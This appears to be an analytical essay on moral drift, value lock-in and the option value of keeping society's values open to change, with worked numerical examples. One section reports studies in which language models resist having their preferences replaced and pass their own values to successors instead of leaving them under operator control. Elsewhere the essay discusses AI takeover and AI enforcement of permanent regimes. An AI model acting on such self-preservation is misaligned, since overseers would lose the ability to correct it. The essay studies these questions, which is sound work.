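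Even if Hanson's forecast is right, calling a culture "maladaptive" means only that it tends to shrink or disappear, not that its values are mistaken. A peaceful society may lose its land to a cruel one without having been wrong about cruelty. Hanson replies that people who disappear can't achieve anything else they care about. That is a good reason for any society to care about its survival, but it doesn't show that the societies that survive have better values.

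### The values that win

Hanson worries that cultures face too little competition. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has the opposite worry about values, which he thinks may face too much. In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, Carlsmith (2025) considers a distant future in which AI systems do nearly all the work. He sets aside the problem of making AI systems do what their owners want, and asks whether people with good values could still lose.

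One reason for hope is what the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. If a rival finds a good way to gain resources, people with better values can copy it and use the resources differently. A developer who wants to build hospitals can buy land the same way as one who wants to build casinos.

The assumption fails if the rival's values are an advantage. Carlsmith imagines "locusts", which want only to grow and to consume resources as fast as possible. They might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. Nobody who had any other use for the galaxy would want to copy them. Rivals in an arms race can bargain because each would prefer to spend less on weapons, but locusts want to burn resources, so nobody could bargain with them in the same way. Less exotic values could win for similar reasons. People who are willing to lie may beat people who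 aren't, as may people who never stop to ask whether they are doing something wrong. This last possibility is a particular problem for anyone who wants to keep values open, since the purpose of doing so is to give people time to reflect.

Carlsmith allows that a world of locusts could have some value, since the locusts would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and might be conscious. But he thinks the best futures would probably require limits on competition, even though enforcing them could take a frightening amount of control and leave less room for exploration and learning. In his talk, he explains how good values could lose, but he doesn't claim to know how likely this is.

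Other writers view competition more favorably. Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, argues that competition created human values. Sauer, in *Moral Teleology*, argues that cultural evolution can explain welcome moral changes, and that moral realism can't. But even if competition made people kind to one another when they needed each other's help, it may not keep doing so when they no longer need that help.

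### What waiting is worth on each account

For the person who is 60 per cent confident in A, fixing A now is worth 68 points. If waiting doesn't reduce the value of the future, and later people build on whichever system they then hold, leaving the choice open is worth 20 points plus 80 times the probability that those people hold the right one.

| What happens to values | Chance that later people are right | Value of waiting | Gain over fixing A |
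|---|---|---|---|
| People learn, with 80% accuracy | 80% | 84 | +16 |
| Everyone keeps A | 60% | 68 | 0 |
| Values drift to A or B with equal chance | 50% | 60 | −8 |
| Values drift to any of ten systems with equal chance | 10% | 28 | −40 |
| The right system wins the competition 80% of the time | 80% | 84 | +16 |
| The wrong system wins the competition 80% of the time | 20% | 36 | −32 |

Under pure drift, what later people value has no connection to what is right. At best they keep A, and waiting gains nothing. If they might drift to B, waiting loses something, because A is more likely to be right. Drift among ten systems is much worse, assuming that A still has a 60 per cent chance of being right and that a future built on any wrong system is worth 20. Waiting longer doesn't help, because the next generation's values would be no better connected to the truth.

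Unlike the landowner, who could ignore useless news, later people can't protect themselves from drift, because if they have drifted to B, they will believe in B and act on it.

Selection can be as good as learning or much worse, depending on why some values spread. If societies with better values prosper because they cooperate better, competition can partly substitute for inquiry into which values are better. If ruthless societies prosper instead, people who care about what is right should act sooner, or at least protect some values from competition while they wait.

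In practice these processes probably occur together. Suppose there is some chance that later people will learn with 80 per cent accuracy, and that otherwise their values will drift to A or B with equal chance. Waiting then helps only if the chance of learning is more than a third. Defenders of openness have to show that a fair amount of moral change is learning, though not all of it.

### How AI might change the process: two models

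AI could affect how much people learn and which values spread. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group of people who use the same AI adviser while trying to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps receiving new but imperfect evidence. The AI combines everyone's opinions and tells them all the result. Each person treats this result as independent evidence, although it includes their own opinion, so they count that opinion twice. The AI then learns from their increased confidence and passes it on to everyone else.

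Whether this causes trouble depends on the product of three numbers: how many people there are, how much the AI trusts each person, and how much each person trusts the AI. A trust of 1 means considering someone's opinion as reliable as one's own. If the product is 1 or less, the group eventually finds the truth. If it is more than 1, the group almost certainly never does, however much evidence it collects. With 100 people, the product exceeds 1 when trust on both sides is slightly above 0.1. When Qiu and colleagues ran the model 15 times with a product of 1.1, the group settled on a false answer every time.

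This result is troubling for anyone who expects people to learn just by having more time. However, the model leaves out things that might help, such as checking facts elsewhere. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to trust each opinion less when it comes from a larger group. And since the model assumes there is a true number to find, it applies to values only if there is something to be right about.

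They also ran a simulation in ordinary language, in which a hundred copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model, played people with opinions on questions from an internet debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for the young. Another copy played an expert but only summarised what the others thought. In all four debates, the simulated people converged on an extreme view, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, they had received instructions about how much to trust the expert, and they saw no new evidence that might have led them to reconsider.

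*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models selection instead. Strangers are paired, and each can cooperate or cheat. They earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 5 and the other person earns nothing. Some people are selfish and always cheat if they can. Others are conditional cooperators, who get extra satisfaction from cooperating with someone who does the same, but cooperate only if they think the other person is at least 50 per cent likely to.

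Suppose 40 per cent of people are conditional cooperators. Without AI, that is too few for them to trust a stranger, so everyone cheats and earns 1. Now suppose people can act through a "moral AI" that cannot cheat, and everyone can see who uses it. Ao and Wu's formulas imply that 70 per cent of the conditional cooperators will adopt it. Conditional cooperators then earn about 1.3 on average, and selfish people, who can safely cheat anyone using the AI, earn about 2.1.

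Everyone is better off than before, but selfish people gain the most. The model assumes that higher-earning types of people become more common, so the share of conditional cooperators falls from 40 per cent towards a sixth. As the share nears a sixth, people stop using the moral AI and go back to cheating. Without the AI, the share would have stayed at 40 per cent.

People can often choose whom they deal with, and the result changes if they can refuse to deal with anyone who isn't using the moral AI. In one possible outcome, everybody uses it, both types earn 3, and conditional cooperators stop declining, although other outcomes still favour the selfish. Ao and Wu have no data on real users, so their model shows only that a technology can make people behave better while making good people rarer.

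### What researchers have observed

Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of narrowing in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They used a language model to pick out ideas about morality, politics or religion in users' messages, and measured how closely related those ideas were. If the AI was repeating people's views back to them, the ideas should have become less diverse over time, and the decline should have sped up when a version trained on newer human data replaced an older one.

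The results were mixed. The ideas became less diverse in conversations with GPT-4 but more diverse in those with GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three version changes that could be studied. A separate analysis of the most active 1 per cent of users, which controlled for language, date and other factors, found that diversity fell after version changes on all six measures. The fall was statistically significant on only two, neither of them the main measure.

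Nobody assigned people to different versions at random, so something else may have caused the changes. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. Laboratory experiments they cite found that AI can influence people's opinions and make those opinions less diverse, but the tasks were often artificial.

What people write to a chatbot is also an imperfect measure of what they value. Someone who used to ask about Buddhism, abortion and taxes, and now asks only about taxes, may have the same morals as before. Even if people's values did become more alike, that wouldn't prove drift. Opinions about whether the sun goes round the Earth also became less diverse, because people learned that it doesn't.

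### How to tell learning from drift

The most useful evidence would come from following the same people for years and repeatedly recording what they know, what they have thought about and what they value. If they are learning, their knowledge should change before their values do. People who learn more should also change their values more than people who learn less but have similar incomes and neighbours. Rehren and Blunden think researchers could collect such data about future changes, although it is too late for past ones. The same records would help to identify selection, in which a population's values change without anyone changing their mind, for example if conditional cooperators become rarer only because they earn less or have fewer children.

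Experiments could test the influence of AI more directly. Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies. Researchers could randomly assign people to receive either the best arguments on each side of a question or replies that mostly repeat their own opinions. A few months later, they could show everyone a relevant new fact. People who had been learning should still respond to it, while people caught in a feedback loop should be more confident and less likely to change their minds.

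Comparisons between countries are useful when they separate the effects of wealth from those of information. If values change in places that get richer without hearing new arguments, but not in places that hear the arguments and stay poor, Hanson's account will look much stronger. People adopting new values against their own interests would be evidence of learning. A slaveholding society that freed its slaves without pressure from anyone would have been a strong example, but Brown knows of none.

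Even good evidence that reasons changed people's minds wouldn't prove that the reasons were good. It would help if, before trying a new way of life, people wrote down what they expected it to be like and what would make them give it up. Otherwise, people whose values have drifted can easily decide that the experiment was a success.

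## Is replacement of human values by AI harder to reverse than generational change?

Drift in values does less damage if people can later notice and correct it. Human generations have so far been free to revise the values they inherited, but AI systems that replaced those values with their own might end that freedom. Robin Hanson, who thinks human values are already drifting dangerously, doubts that AI is a special cause for alarm.

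### Hanson's comparison

In September 2026, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson described what he considers the main argument for expecting AI to kill everyone. AI systems will plausibly dominate the world eventually, and people will then be at their mercy. The outcome would depend on the middle of the range of AI values, with each system weighted by its power, because the other systems could overrule a few murderous ones. Hanson thinks today's language models are more law-abiding than most people and value human beings more than most people do. The fear is that AI values will change later, and nobody can prove that they won't.

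Hanson accepts that they could. Only a mind that kept its values in a "lockbox", separate from its other parts, would be safe from drift. Most minds spread their values over many parts, so the values change when the parts do. A nurse's kindness, for instance, depends on her habits, her memories of particular patients and her beliefs about pain, and a few years in a badly run hospital can alter all of these.

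Hanson argues that if value drift could lead AI systems to want to kill their makers, it could just as plausibly lead some human generation to want to kill the people who came before it. When he asks those who fear AI why they don't also fear their own descendants, most answer that kindness is part of human DNA, which changes slowly. He replies that culture now shapes most of what people value, and gives the Aztecs as an example of how alien human values can be. Human values have changed quickly for a century and a half and show no sign of slowing.

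Hanson adds that he worries less about descendants turning on their ancestors, because he thinks evolution strongly discourages it. That restraint may not carry over to AI systems, which have a very different history. A commenter on the post who shares Hanson's worry about human culture objected that the middle of the range isn't all that matters, because extreme AI systems that want to wipe people out need to succeed only once, while those that defend people have to win every time. The commenter acknowledged that the same is true of extreme people.

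Hanson argues that anyone who thinks AI values would be no worse than ours, but fears them because they would change faster, should be just as afraid of emulations, which are computer copies of human brains.

### The reply from irreversibility

Another reply to Hanson is that the size of a change in values matters less than whether anyone can reverse it. A generation that glorifies war may have children who read the letters of dead soldiers and become pacifists. But if AI systems that glorified war took over and never reconsidered, nobody could correct them.

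This reply has to specify who loses the ability to revise human values. People who died in 1800 can't reverse any later change in those values, so for them the change was as final as a conquest. Everyone who dies loses this ability, so the fact that people alive today would lose it can't by itself make replacement by AI worse. The claim must be that human successors can revise their values, and would do so for good enough reasons, while AI successors couldn't or wouldn't.

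Even without AI, some changes in human values are irreversible. In the thirteenth century, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, which killed about 200,000 of them. MacAskill uses this example in *Persistent Path-Dependence* and notes that Catharism had vanished from Europe by 1350. Later Europeans could still change their religion, but they had no Cathars left to learn from. People can destroy a particular set of values in this way, but they have never stopped a whole civilisation's values from changing.

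### How rulers could make values permanent

Finnveden and colleagues argue that advanced AI could remove most of the reasons why governments that wanted to last forever have failed. The table combines their list of reasons with MacAskill's.

| Means of making values permanent | Source of change it would remove | That source at work in the past |
|---|---|---|
| Storing whole minds | Loss of detail when one generation hands its values to the next | Nobody can ask the authors of the Bible about a new technology |
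| Checking against an original copy | Gradual reinterpretation | Judges, not the founders, now decide what the US Constitution means |
| Enforcement by AI | Coups and revolts | Soldiers have often joined a coup or let it succeed |
| Very long lives | New leaders and new generations | Soviet and Chinese ideology shifted after leaders died |
| Designed successors | Children who reject their parents' values | Youth movements have repeatedly changed Western culture |
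| Self-modification | People changing their own minds | Believers lose their faith |
| An end to outside competition | Conquest and foreign example | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war after 12 years |
| An end to new inventions | Technologies that favour new values | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread |

Written laws preserve only what their authors thought to write down. A ruler could instead store a mind, either an emulation of a person or an AI system that had spent years discussing difficult cases with the founders, and ask it about situations that nobody foresaw. Computers can also copy information almost perfectly. Suppose each copy of a file has a 1 per cent chance of an error in a certain line. If the ruler keeps copies on three machines and uses the version that most of them share, the chance that most are wrong is about 1 in 3,400. With seven machines it is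 about 1 in 3 million. These figures assume that the errors are independent. A single fire could destroy all the machines if they were kept together, so the ruler would keep them in different places.

Storing a perfect copy of an AI system doesn't stop the running system from changing as it learns, and a system that runs a country has to learn. MacAskill proposes reloading the original system from time to time to check its successors. Finnveden and colleagues would reload several copies, give each the same facts in a different order, and let them compare their conclusions. Systems that do routine work could go back to a tested state every day.

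These checks could also prevent learning. Under this scheme, one sign of drift is that a less informed version of the system objects to what the more informed version now wants. But a less informed version may also object to a change that comes from a discovery. If an argument kept causing trouble, the institution could keep its systems from ever encountering it again, or could stop philosophical inquiry altogether. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that their methods would suppress changes that come from reflection as well as those that nobody wants, but they hope that few institutions would refuse to do any philosophy.

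Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey. AI systems that shared the regime's goals could do those jobs and watch everyone else. Finnveden and colleagues note that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain, or more. At that price, giving everyone an AI guard would cost about $88,000 per person per year. If the price fell tenfold every decade, near the slow end of the historical range they cite, the cost would be under $900 after twenty years. They think far less surveillance would probably be enough. Two countries could also use AI to enforce a permanent treaty, if each could verify that the other's military and police systems would obey it.

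To illustrate what long lives could do, MacAskill imagines that Stalin had uploaded his mind in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. It isn't clear how much change death causes now. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the problem of succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis in which Anders Sandberg found that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer.

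A regime that designed its citizens wouldn't need to watch them, because they would sincerely approve of it. Designed successors could make values permanent even in a free country. Max Planck suggested that science advances when older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, well-meaning parents who could choose their children's moral opinions might end that progress.

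Adults might do the same to themselves. MacAskill gives the example of a religious zealot who alters his own brain so that no evidence could shake his faith. He expects ordinary people might also feel pressure to prove their loyalty by making themselves permanently incapable of sympathy for whatever their neighbours most despise.

The last two rows of the table concern shocks from outside. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and no prosperous foreigners to make its citizens doubt the system. Independent states could also become permanent if defence were much easier than attack. MacAskill thinks this might happen once people settle other star systems, since whoever reached a star first could hold it indefinitely. New inventions would stop disrupting society once there was nothing important left to invent.

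Hanson suspects that people who trust human drift and fear AI drift are attributing some special power to carbon. The means in the table suggest a better reason to treat digital minds differently: people can copy them exactly, inspect them and reset them. The same is true of emulations, so on this point Hanson is right that anyone who fears AI should fear emulations too. But the table also shows that values could become permanent without AI systems having values of their own, because in nearly all these cases the AI could be an obedient tool that makes some human being's values permanent.

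### Could anyone really do this?

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his 2022 review of *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson argued that immortality is nowhere near enough to make values permanent. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age, but it still stops working properly over time. For values to become permanent everywhere, some power would have to keep its own values stable and also take over the world. The only scenario he found in the book that might produce such a power was a single AI system rapidly outgrowing everyone else, which he considers unlikely. He added that even a power that ruled Earth would face competition from aliens in about a billion years.

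The point about firms counts against arguments that rely on long life alone, but the people in a firm change over time, and a firm can't restore its founders from a saved copy. MacAskill's later essay also describes routes to lock-in that don't require a single AI system to take over, such as treaties and strong defences. A mistake can matter even if it lasts far less than a billion years.

Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, is less confident than MacAskill. He had argued that this century could be the most important in history, partly because societies might become stable for billions of years, but he admits that he hadn't supported this claim well. He thinks technology could plausibly end ageing, population change, natural disasters and the difficulty of controlling a large country. Competition between societies is harder to end, because governments with advanced technology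 could still attack one another. It might end if one country gained a huge lead, if the great powers agreed to divide up the galaxy and kept to the agreement, or if attacking became too difficult.

Values might not stay open to change even if competition continued. Like Carlsmith, Karnofsky thinks the most aggressive beings might then take over most of the galaxy. Nobody would have chosen their values or made them permanent, but anyone who revised them would risk losing to competitors. He contrasts this with a future of real freedom and diversity, which people might have to protect deliberately. Hanson sees a danger in that protection, because a central power strong enough to limit competition while everyone reflects might also fix its values for good.

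Hanson's remark about lockboxes raises another doubt. Finnveden and colleagues agree that AI systems' values may be mixed in with the rest of their knowledge, as people's are, and that learning might then change those values. A system's goals also depend on its concepts. If its makers tell it to protect families, and its concept of a family gradually changes, its goal will change even though the stored instruction stays the same. Nobody yet knows how to give advanced AI systems exactly the goals their makers want, either. Finnveden and colleagues think this problem would be easier for a dominant government, which could use slow and expensive methods without worrying about rivals.

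They are confident that a government could store its goals and fend off attackers, but less confident that its AI systems would keep those goals. On balance, they think a government that wanted to eliminate drift from within probably could. They know of no convincing objection, but can't show they have thought of every source of drift. They are most confident about a society that stayed on Earth for millions of years and gave up growth and new technology, since it would have little to learn.

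If Hanson is right that nobody can permanently fix an AI's values, AI values will keep changing, and replacement by AI will look more like generational change than his opponents suppose. If he is wrong, the main danger from AI is that its values will stop changing. The fear of drift and the fear of permanence therefore partly conflict, but both could come true, since AI values could drift for a while and then become fixed at a bad moment.

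### Do language models resist changes to their values?

An AI system that wanted to keep its present values would have a motive to make them permanent. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of such a desire in language models. They repeatedly asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer, using short descriptions of 500 events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. From the answers, they calculated a score, or utility, for each event.

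Mazeika and colleagues then described futures in which one of the model's preferences had reversed. Suppose a model strongly prefers a cure for malaria to a parrot, and slightly prefers the parrot to a canary. The researchers asked it to compare various events with a future in which it preferred the parrot to the cure, and with one in which it preferred the canary to the parrot. A reversal counts as more severe the further apart the two original scores were. A model that gives lower scores to more severe reversals is less willing to accept changes to its deeply held preferences. They found that larger models were less willing to accept such changes than smaller ones.

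They stress that this doesn't show models actively resisting anyone who tries to change them. It also isn't clear that the result counts against openness. The model got no reason for the reversal, so the test measured its attitude to something like drift. A thoughtful person would also be dismayed to learn that she would one day care more about parrots than about malaria, but she might still change her mind if she heard a good argument.

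Later studies raise doubts about the scores. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 of the statements from the earlier study and wrote stronger and weaker versions of each, making a ladder of seven versions per statement. They compared every version with 30 other statements and counted how often the model's preference for the ladder statement never fell as that statement improved. For example, a model that prefers a clean river to a new museum should still choose the river if it is even cleaner.

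With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the smallest version of GPT-5.4 passed 25 per cent of the time, the middle one 54 per cent and the largest 41 per cent. With reasoning switched on, the figures were 58, 74 and 59 per cent. The test is strict, because a single small dip counts as a failure. Still, the larger models weren't consistently more coherent, although the 2025 study would lead one to expect them to be. Ajayi and colleagues didn't repeat the test with reversed preferences, so nobody knows whether that result would hold.

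Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found coherent preferences that didn't seem to motivate the models. They asked seven models to write essays, grant proposals and other texts for an imaginary competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if they won. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the text written for the model's favoured outcome 51 per cent of the time, about what chance would produce. When the researchers simply urged the models to do their best, the judges preferred the result 77 per cent of the time. A model that expresses a preference for keeping its values may therefore do nothing to keep them, although none of the prizes involved the model's own values.

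How a model describes itself also makes a difference. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained copies of five models to give different answers to what "I" refers to: the model's preferences, its goal, a file of numbers, a running program or a family of models. The training texts contained no wishes or value judgements. Hao and Ho then asked each copy whether it would approve a plan to replace one of these things.

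Copies that identified with their preferences rejected a plan to replace those preferences 24 percentage points more often than the untrained models did; for copies that identified with their goal, the increase was 8 points. Most copies also became more willing to accept changes to things they didn't identify with. Developers may therefore be able to make a system more or less attached to its current values through what they teach it about itself.

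Hao and Ho also asked the models to choose settings for a more capable successor. The untrained models nearly always chose a successor that would follow its human operator, while copies that identified with their goal or preferences chose to make it a continuation of themselves about 44 per cent of the time. In another question, where the model was the last to hold its preferences and nobody could alter the successor's settings afterwards, even the untrained models passed on their own preferences in 98 per cent of answers. This is the closest any of these tests comes to designed successors, but the models were only choosing between options in an imaginary situation.

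Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let models make real changes, but only to their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Six models started with an empty prompt and rewrote it as often as they liked, up to a limit. Honesty, clarity and curiosity kept appearing in the prompts, even in one run with more than 100 rewrites. However, the study measured the content of the prompts, not how the models behaved. The underlying models also stayed the same, so they may have kept writing down values they had already learned in training.

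None of these experiments gave a model a chance to block a real change to its values. They also don't show whether stubbornness in an AI system would be good or bad. A system that refused to help anyone abolish elections would be resisting a change to its values, but it would also help keep society's values open to change. A perfectly obedient system would accept every change its owner wanted, but if the owner were a dictator who never wanted any, the dictator's values would still be permanent.

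### When humans make their own values permanent

If replacement by AI is worse than generational change because it is permanent, then making values permanent is just as bad when humans do it. A zealot who makes his faith unshakeable prevents his later self from changing his values, which is what people fear AI will do to humanity. Parents who permanently fixed their children's moral opinions, or a government that had AI systems enforce its constitution forever, would do the same to many more people.

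In the example of A and B, learning later adds the same value whether society consists of humans or of AI systems. The example divides the future into ten equal periods. In the first, society's values are equally likely to drift to any of ten systems, so that period is worth 28 on the usual scale. If society then learns, and has an 80 per cent chance of holding the right values in each later period, those periods are worth 84 each and the average over all ten is 78.4. If its values become permanent in the first period, the average is 28. Learning later therefore adds 50.4 points.

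This assumes that a future built on the right values is equally good whoever builds it. If so, a future with AI successors who kept learning (78.4) would also be better than one with humans who permanently fixed A (68).

So the reply to Hanson only partly succeeds. It gives a good reason to worry more about the next few centuries than about the last few, because people may soon have tools for making values permanent that no earlier generation had. It doesn't give a reason to prefer human successors to AI ones as such. MacAskill makes a similar point about the very long term. If AI systems took over, they would probably build their own civilisation, so anyone who objects to the long-term result has to judge that this civilisation would be worse than a human one. He suspects that most readers will think it would be. But he sees no strong reason why people should be entitled to a view on that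 question but not on, say, whether American or Chinese dominance would be better.

### AI successors that keep revising

Developers may be able to build AI systems that keep revising their values. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to alter an AI system's goal so that the system has no incentive to protect that goal from changes. Ordinarily, a system with the goal of reaching a target has a reason to avoid being shut down before it gets there. The altered system still heads straight for the target but accepts a request to stop. The method removes a system's reasons to preserve itself as a means to something else, but it can't make a system accept changes if its original goal includes preserving itself for its own sake. A modified version of the method also makes any new systems the first one creates willing to accept changes.

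But AI successors that accept changes to their values won't necessarily make good ones themselves. If humans decide which changes to make, they are still in control, and AI hasn't replaced them. AI successors would keep values fully open only if they could recognise good reasons to change their values and act on those reasons without human approval.

Many people would object even to successors like that, partly because replacement takes the choice from people who are still alive. Generations overlap, so a woman of seventy can argue with her grandchildren about what matters, and vote against them, until she dies. A sudden handover to AI would take away her say and her grandchildren's at the same time. This objection would apply even if the AI systems were wiser than anyone alive, but it is weaker against a slow handover that people had agreed to. If the systems took power by killing people,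 the killing would be an obvious objection, whichever values were better.

People may also prefer human successors out of attachment, just as a farmer may want his land to stay in the family even if a stranger would farm it better. This isn't irrational, but it isn't an argument from option value, because the farmer doesn't expect his family to learn more about farming than the stranger would. In the example, someone who preferred humans who fixed A to AI successors who kept learning would have to value human control in itself at more than 10.4 points.

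## Would those who inherit the choice use it well?

A landowner who preserves a forest to learn more about it will still own it when the information comes in. But people who keep a society's values open to change usually die before anyone makes the final choice. Their successors make it, and may ignore what they could learn, or learn it and not care. The inquiry that is right 80 per cent of the time is worth 84 points only if those successors act on its conclusion.

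### The option is missing where people most need it

The main objection comes from a debate about human extinction. Some people aren't sure that humanity's future will contain more good than bad. According to the option value argument, they should still want to prevent extinction, because it is final, while survivors could choose it later. Rozendal (2019), in *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, cites MacAskill's 2014 version, in which a surviving humanity could always let itself die out later or, more realistically, reduce its numbers.

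Rozendal replies that an option has value only if its holders will be able and willing to use it. A society wise and coordinated enough to end itself for good moral reasons would probably have a bright future, and so no need to. The futures people fear come from societies that are powerful but unwise, or that can't act together, and these would be unwilling or unable to use the option. Rozendal allows for a few unusual cases in which a wise society would have reason to end itself. But a small, ambitious group could also use the option to end humanity when its prospects were excellent.

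Brauner and Grosse-Holz had made the same argument about settling space in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They think most of the expected long-run harm comes from futures under indifferent or malicious rulers, who would decide worse than we could today. They add, in a passage quoted in *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, that people good enough to give up space for moral reasons would probably settle it fairly well anyway. They still favour preventing extinction, partly because efforts to prevent it often also promote peace and cooperation.

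In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor writes for people who think preventing bad things, especially suffering, matters more than creating good ones. According to what he calls the "naive" option value argument, these people should work on survival now and leave moral philosophy to their descendants. He objects that their view would then guide the future "in precisely the one instance where it is least needed", when careful and compassionate people are already in charge. He expects most future suffering to come from events that pass a point of no return by accident.

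*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* also quotes Anthony DiGiovanni, who says this could happen if people scatter to distant stars before they have reflected together for long enough, or if AI systems permanently take power from humans.

One commenter on that post doubts that even thoughtful humans would choose well. Many people believe in harsh retribution, or would accept great suffering for the sake of great happiness, and reflection might not change their minds. The commenter thinks the option value argument works best for a person whose own options stay open, though even that person might become selfish or corrupt.

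### What the objection doesn't reach

Gloor doesn't think the option is worthless. He gives three reasons why it still counts:

- Even after long reflection, some risk of a terrible outcome will remain, and careful descendants could reduce it.
- Descendants will know more about the world, which could change their view of the dangers. For example, they might come to worry more about failing to prevent suffering and less about causing it.
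- The conclusions people reach may be linked to how well things turn out. If many people decide after reflection that a large, happy civilisation is worth creating, the future will probably be better by that standard than it looks to someone who is still unsure.

Gloor thinks that someone who gives only a small probability, say 1 to 20 per cent, to moral views on which a happy future is extremely valuable shouldn't make preventing extinction a top priority just for its option value. If they give those views a reasonably large probability, he thinks option value becomes highly relevant.

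The objection is also limited mostly to preventing extinction. Another commenter reasonably asked for a title that mentioned extinction, because readers might otherwise conclude that keeping options open never works. Preventing extinction ensures that somebody will be there to decide, but it does little to determine who. Other ways of keeping options open do affect who decides. For example, a law that stops any party from taking permanent control makes it less likely that a malicious ruler will inherit the choice. Gloor himself recommends building AI systems that accept correction, since people would then have longer to notice flaws in them.

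Good people will rarely need the option of ending humanity, but they may badly need the option of changing their values, because kind and careful people can be wrong about whether A or B is right. If they inherit A, can't revise it, and B is right, their future is worth 20 however kind they are. So the inquiry can be worth 16 points, before subtracting any loss from waiting, to the people who, according to the objection, have no use for the option.

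However, the alternative to trusting later people is also more attractive here than in the debate about extinction, where it means having no later people. In the A/B example, the alternative is to fix A, which is worth 68 and might keep the choice from people who would use it badly. Anyone who prefers openness therefore needs some idea of how likely such people are to inherit the choice.

### How much distrust the argument can bear

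Suppose the inquiry is right 80 per cent of the time and waiting costs 5 points, whoever ends up deciding. If later deciders follow the inquiry, waiting is worth 84 − 5 = 79, which is 11 more than fixing A. Let m be the chance that they ignore it and install something worth v instead. Waiting is then worth

(1 − m) × 84 + m × v − 5.

This is more than 68 only if m × (84 − v) is less than 11, so the highest acceptable chance is

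m = 11/(84 − v).

The limit is 11/64, or about 17 per cent, if bad deciders would install something worth 20, the same as the wrong system. It falls to 11/184, or about 6 per cent, if they would install something worth −100, which is much worse than no world at all. The table gives the limit for other inquiries and other costs.

| Inquiry and cost of waiting | Limit if bad deciders install something worth 20 | Limit if they install something worth −100 |
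|---|---|---|
| Always right, cost 5 | 34% | 13.5% |
| Right 80% of the time, no cost | 25% | 9% |
| Right 80% of the time, cost 5 | 17% | 6% |
| Right 80% of the time, cost 12 | 6% | 2% |
| Right 70% of the time, cost 5 | 5% | 2% |

The more there is to learn, the more people can distrust their successors and still have reason to leave the choice open. If the inquiry would improve only slightly on their present judgement, even a small chance of bad deciders makes fixing A the better choice.

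Which column is more realistic depends on what bad deciders would want. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that future people will probably care about things we also value or are neutral about, and are very unlikely to value exactly what we consider bad. This suggests that a disappointing future is more likely than a monstrous one. But they also point out that people can do enormous harm without wanting to, as they did when their demand for meat led to factory farming. Gloor is more pessimistic, and guesses that a nearly ideal future is about 40 times less likely than the many futures in which space is settled with much less happiness. Neither view rests on data that could show whether m is 5 or 25 per cent.

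The calculation so far leaves out the chance that fixing A fails to keep out bad rulers. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody will overthrow A even after it is fixed and install something worth −100. Fixing A is then worth only 0.9 × 68 − 0.1 × 100 = 51.2, and waiting is better as long as m is below about 15 per cent. So leaving the choice open can raise the danger by about 5 percentage points and still be worthwhile. For people who distrust their successors, the relevant question is how much more harm those successors could do if the choice were left open, since some of them would do harm even if A were fixed.

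### Commitment against flexibility

People don't have to choose between trusting later deciders completely and leaving them nothing to decide. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, studied how to combine the two. In their model, a person divides an amount of money y between spending c now and saving k for later. Her later self, who will make the decision, knows something that her earlier self doesn't, namely how urgent this year's needs are. But the later self also cares too little about the future. If urgency is θ, the earlier self wants to make

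θU(c) + W(k)

as large as possible, on average over all the values θ might take. The later self instead maximises

θU(c) + βW(k),

where β is less than 1. U and W measure the satisfaction from spending and from savings, and a lower β means a stronger temptation to spend. The earlier self can't choose for the later one, but she can remove some of the later one's options in advance.

Suppose a woman has £90,000, satisfaction is the natural logarithm of the amount in both cases, β is 0.8, and θ is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1.5. The formulas of Amador and colleagues then imply that the best rule is to save at least £40,000 and otherwise do as she likes.

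| Urgency of this year's needs | Savings the earlier self would want | Savings if the later self is free | Savings under the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | £60,000 | £55,400 | £55,400 |
| 1 | £45,000 | £40,000 | £40,000 |
| 1.5 | £36,000 | £31,300 | £40,000 |

When the later self's needs have urgency θ, she spends as the earlier self would at urgency θ/0.8. When urgency is above 1.2, she therefore spends as if it were above 1.5, though it never exceeds 1.5. No need could justify that much spending, so the earlier self loses nothing by ruling it out. The best minimum for saving is stricter and takes effect at an urgency of 1. Urgency in the cases it affects averages 1.25, at which the earlier self would choose to save 90,000/2.25 = £40,000.

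The rule is a compromise. It makes the woman save £4,000 too much when her needs are greatest and lets her save £4,600 too little when they are mildest. The minimum should be higher if the temptation is stronger, and would be about £43,400 if β were 0.6.

Amador and colleagues show that a minimum with complete freedom above it is the best possible rule under certain conditions:

- Only the later self can observe how urgent the needs are. If outsiders could check, the earlier self could write a contract with a separate amount for every case.
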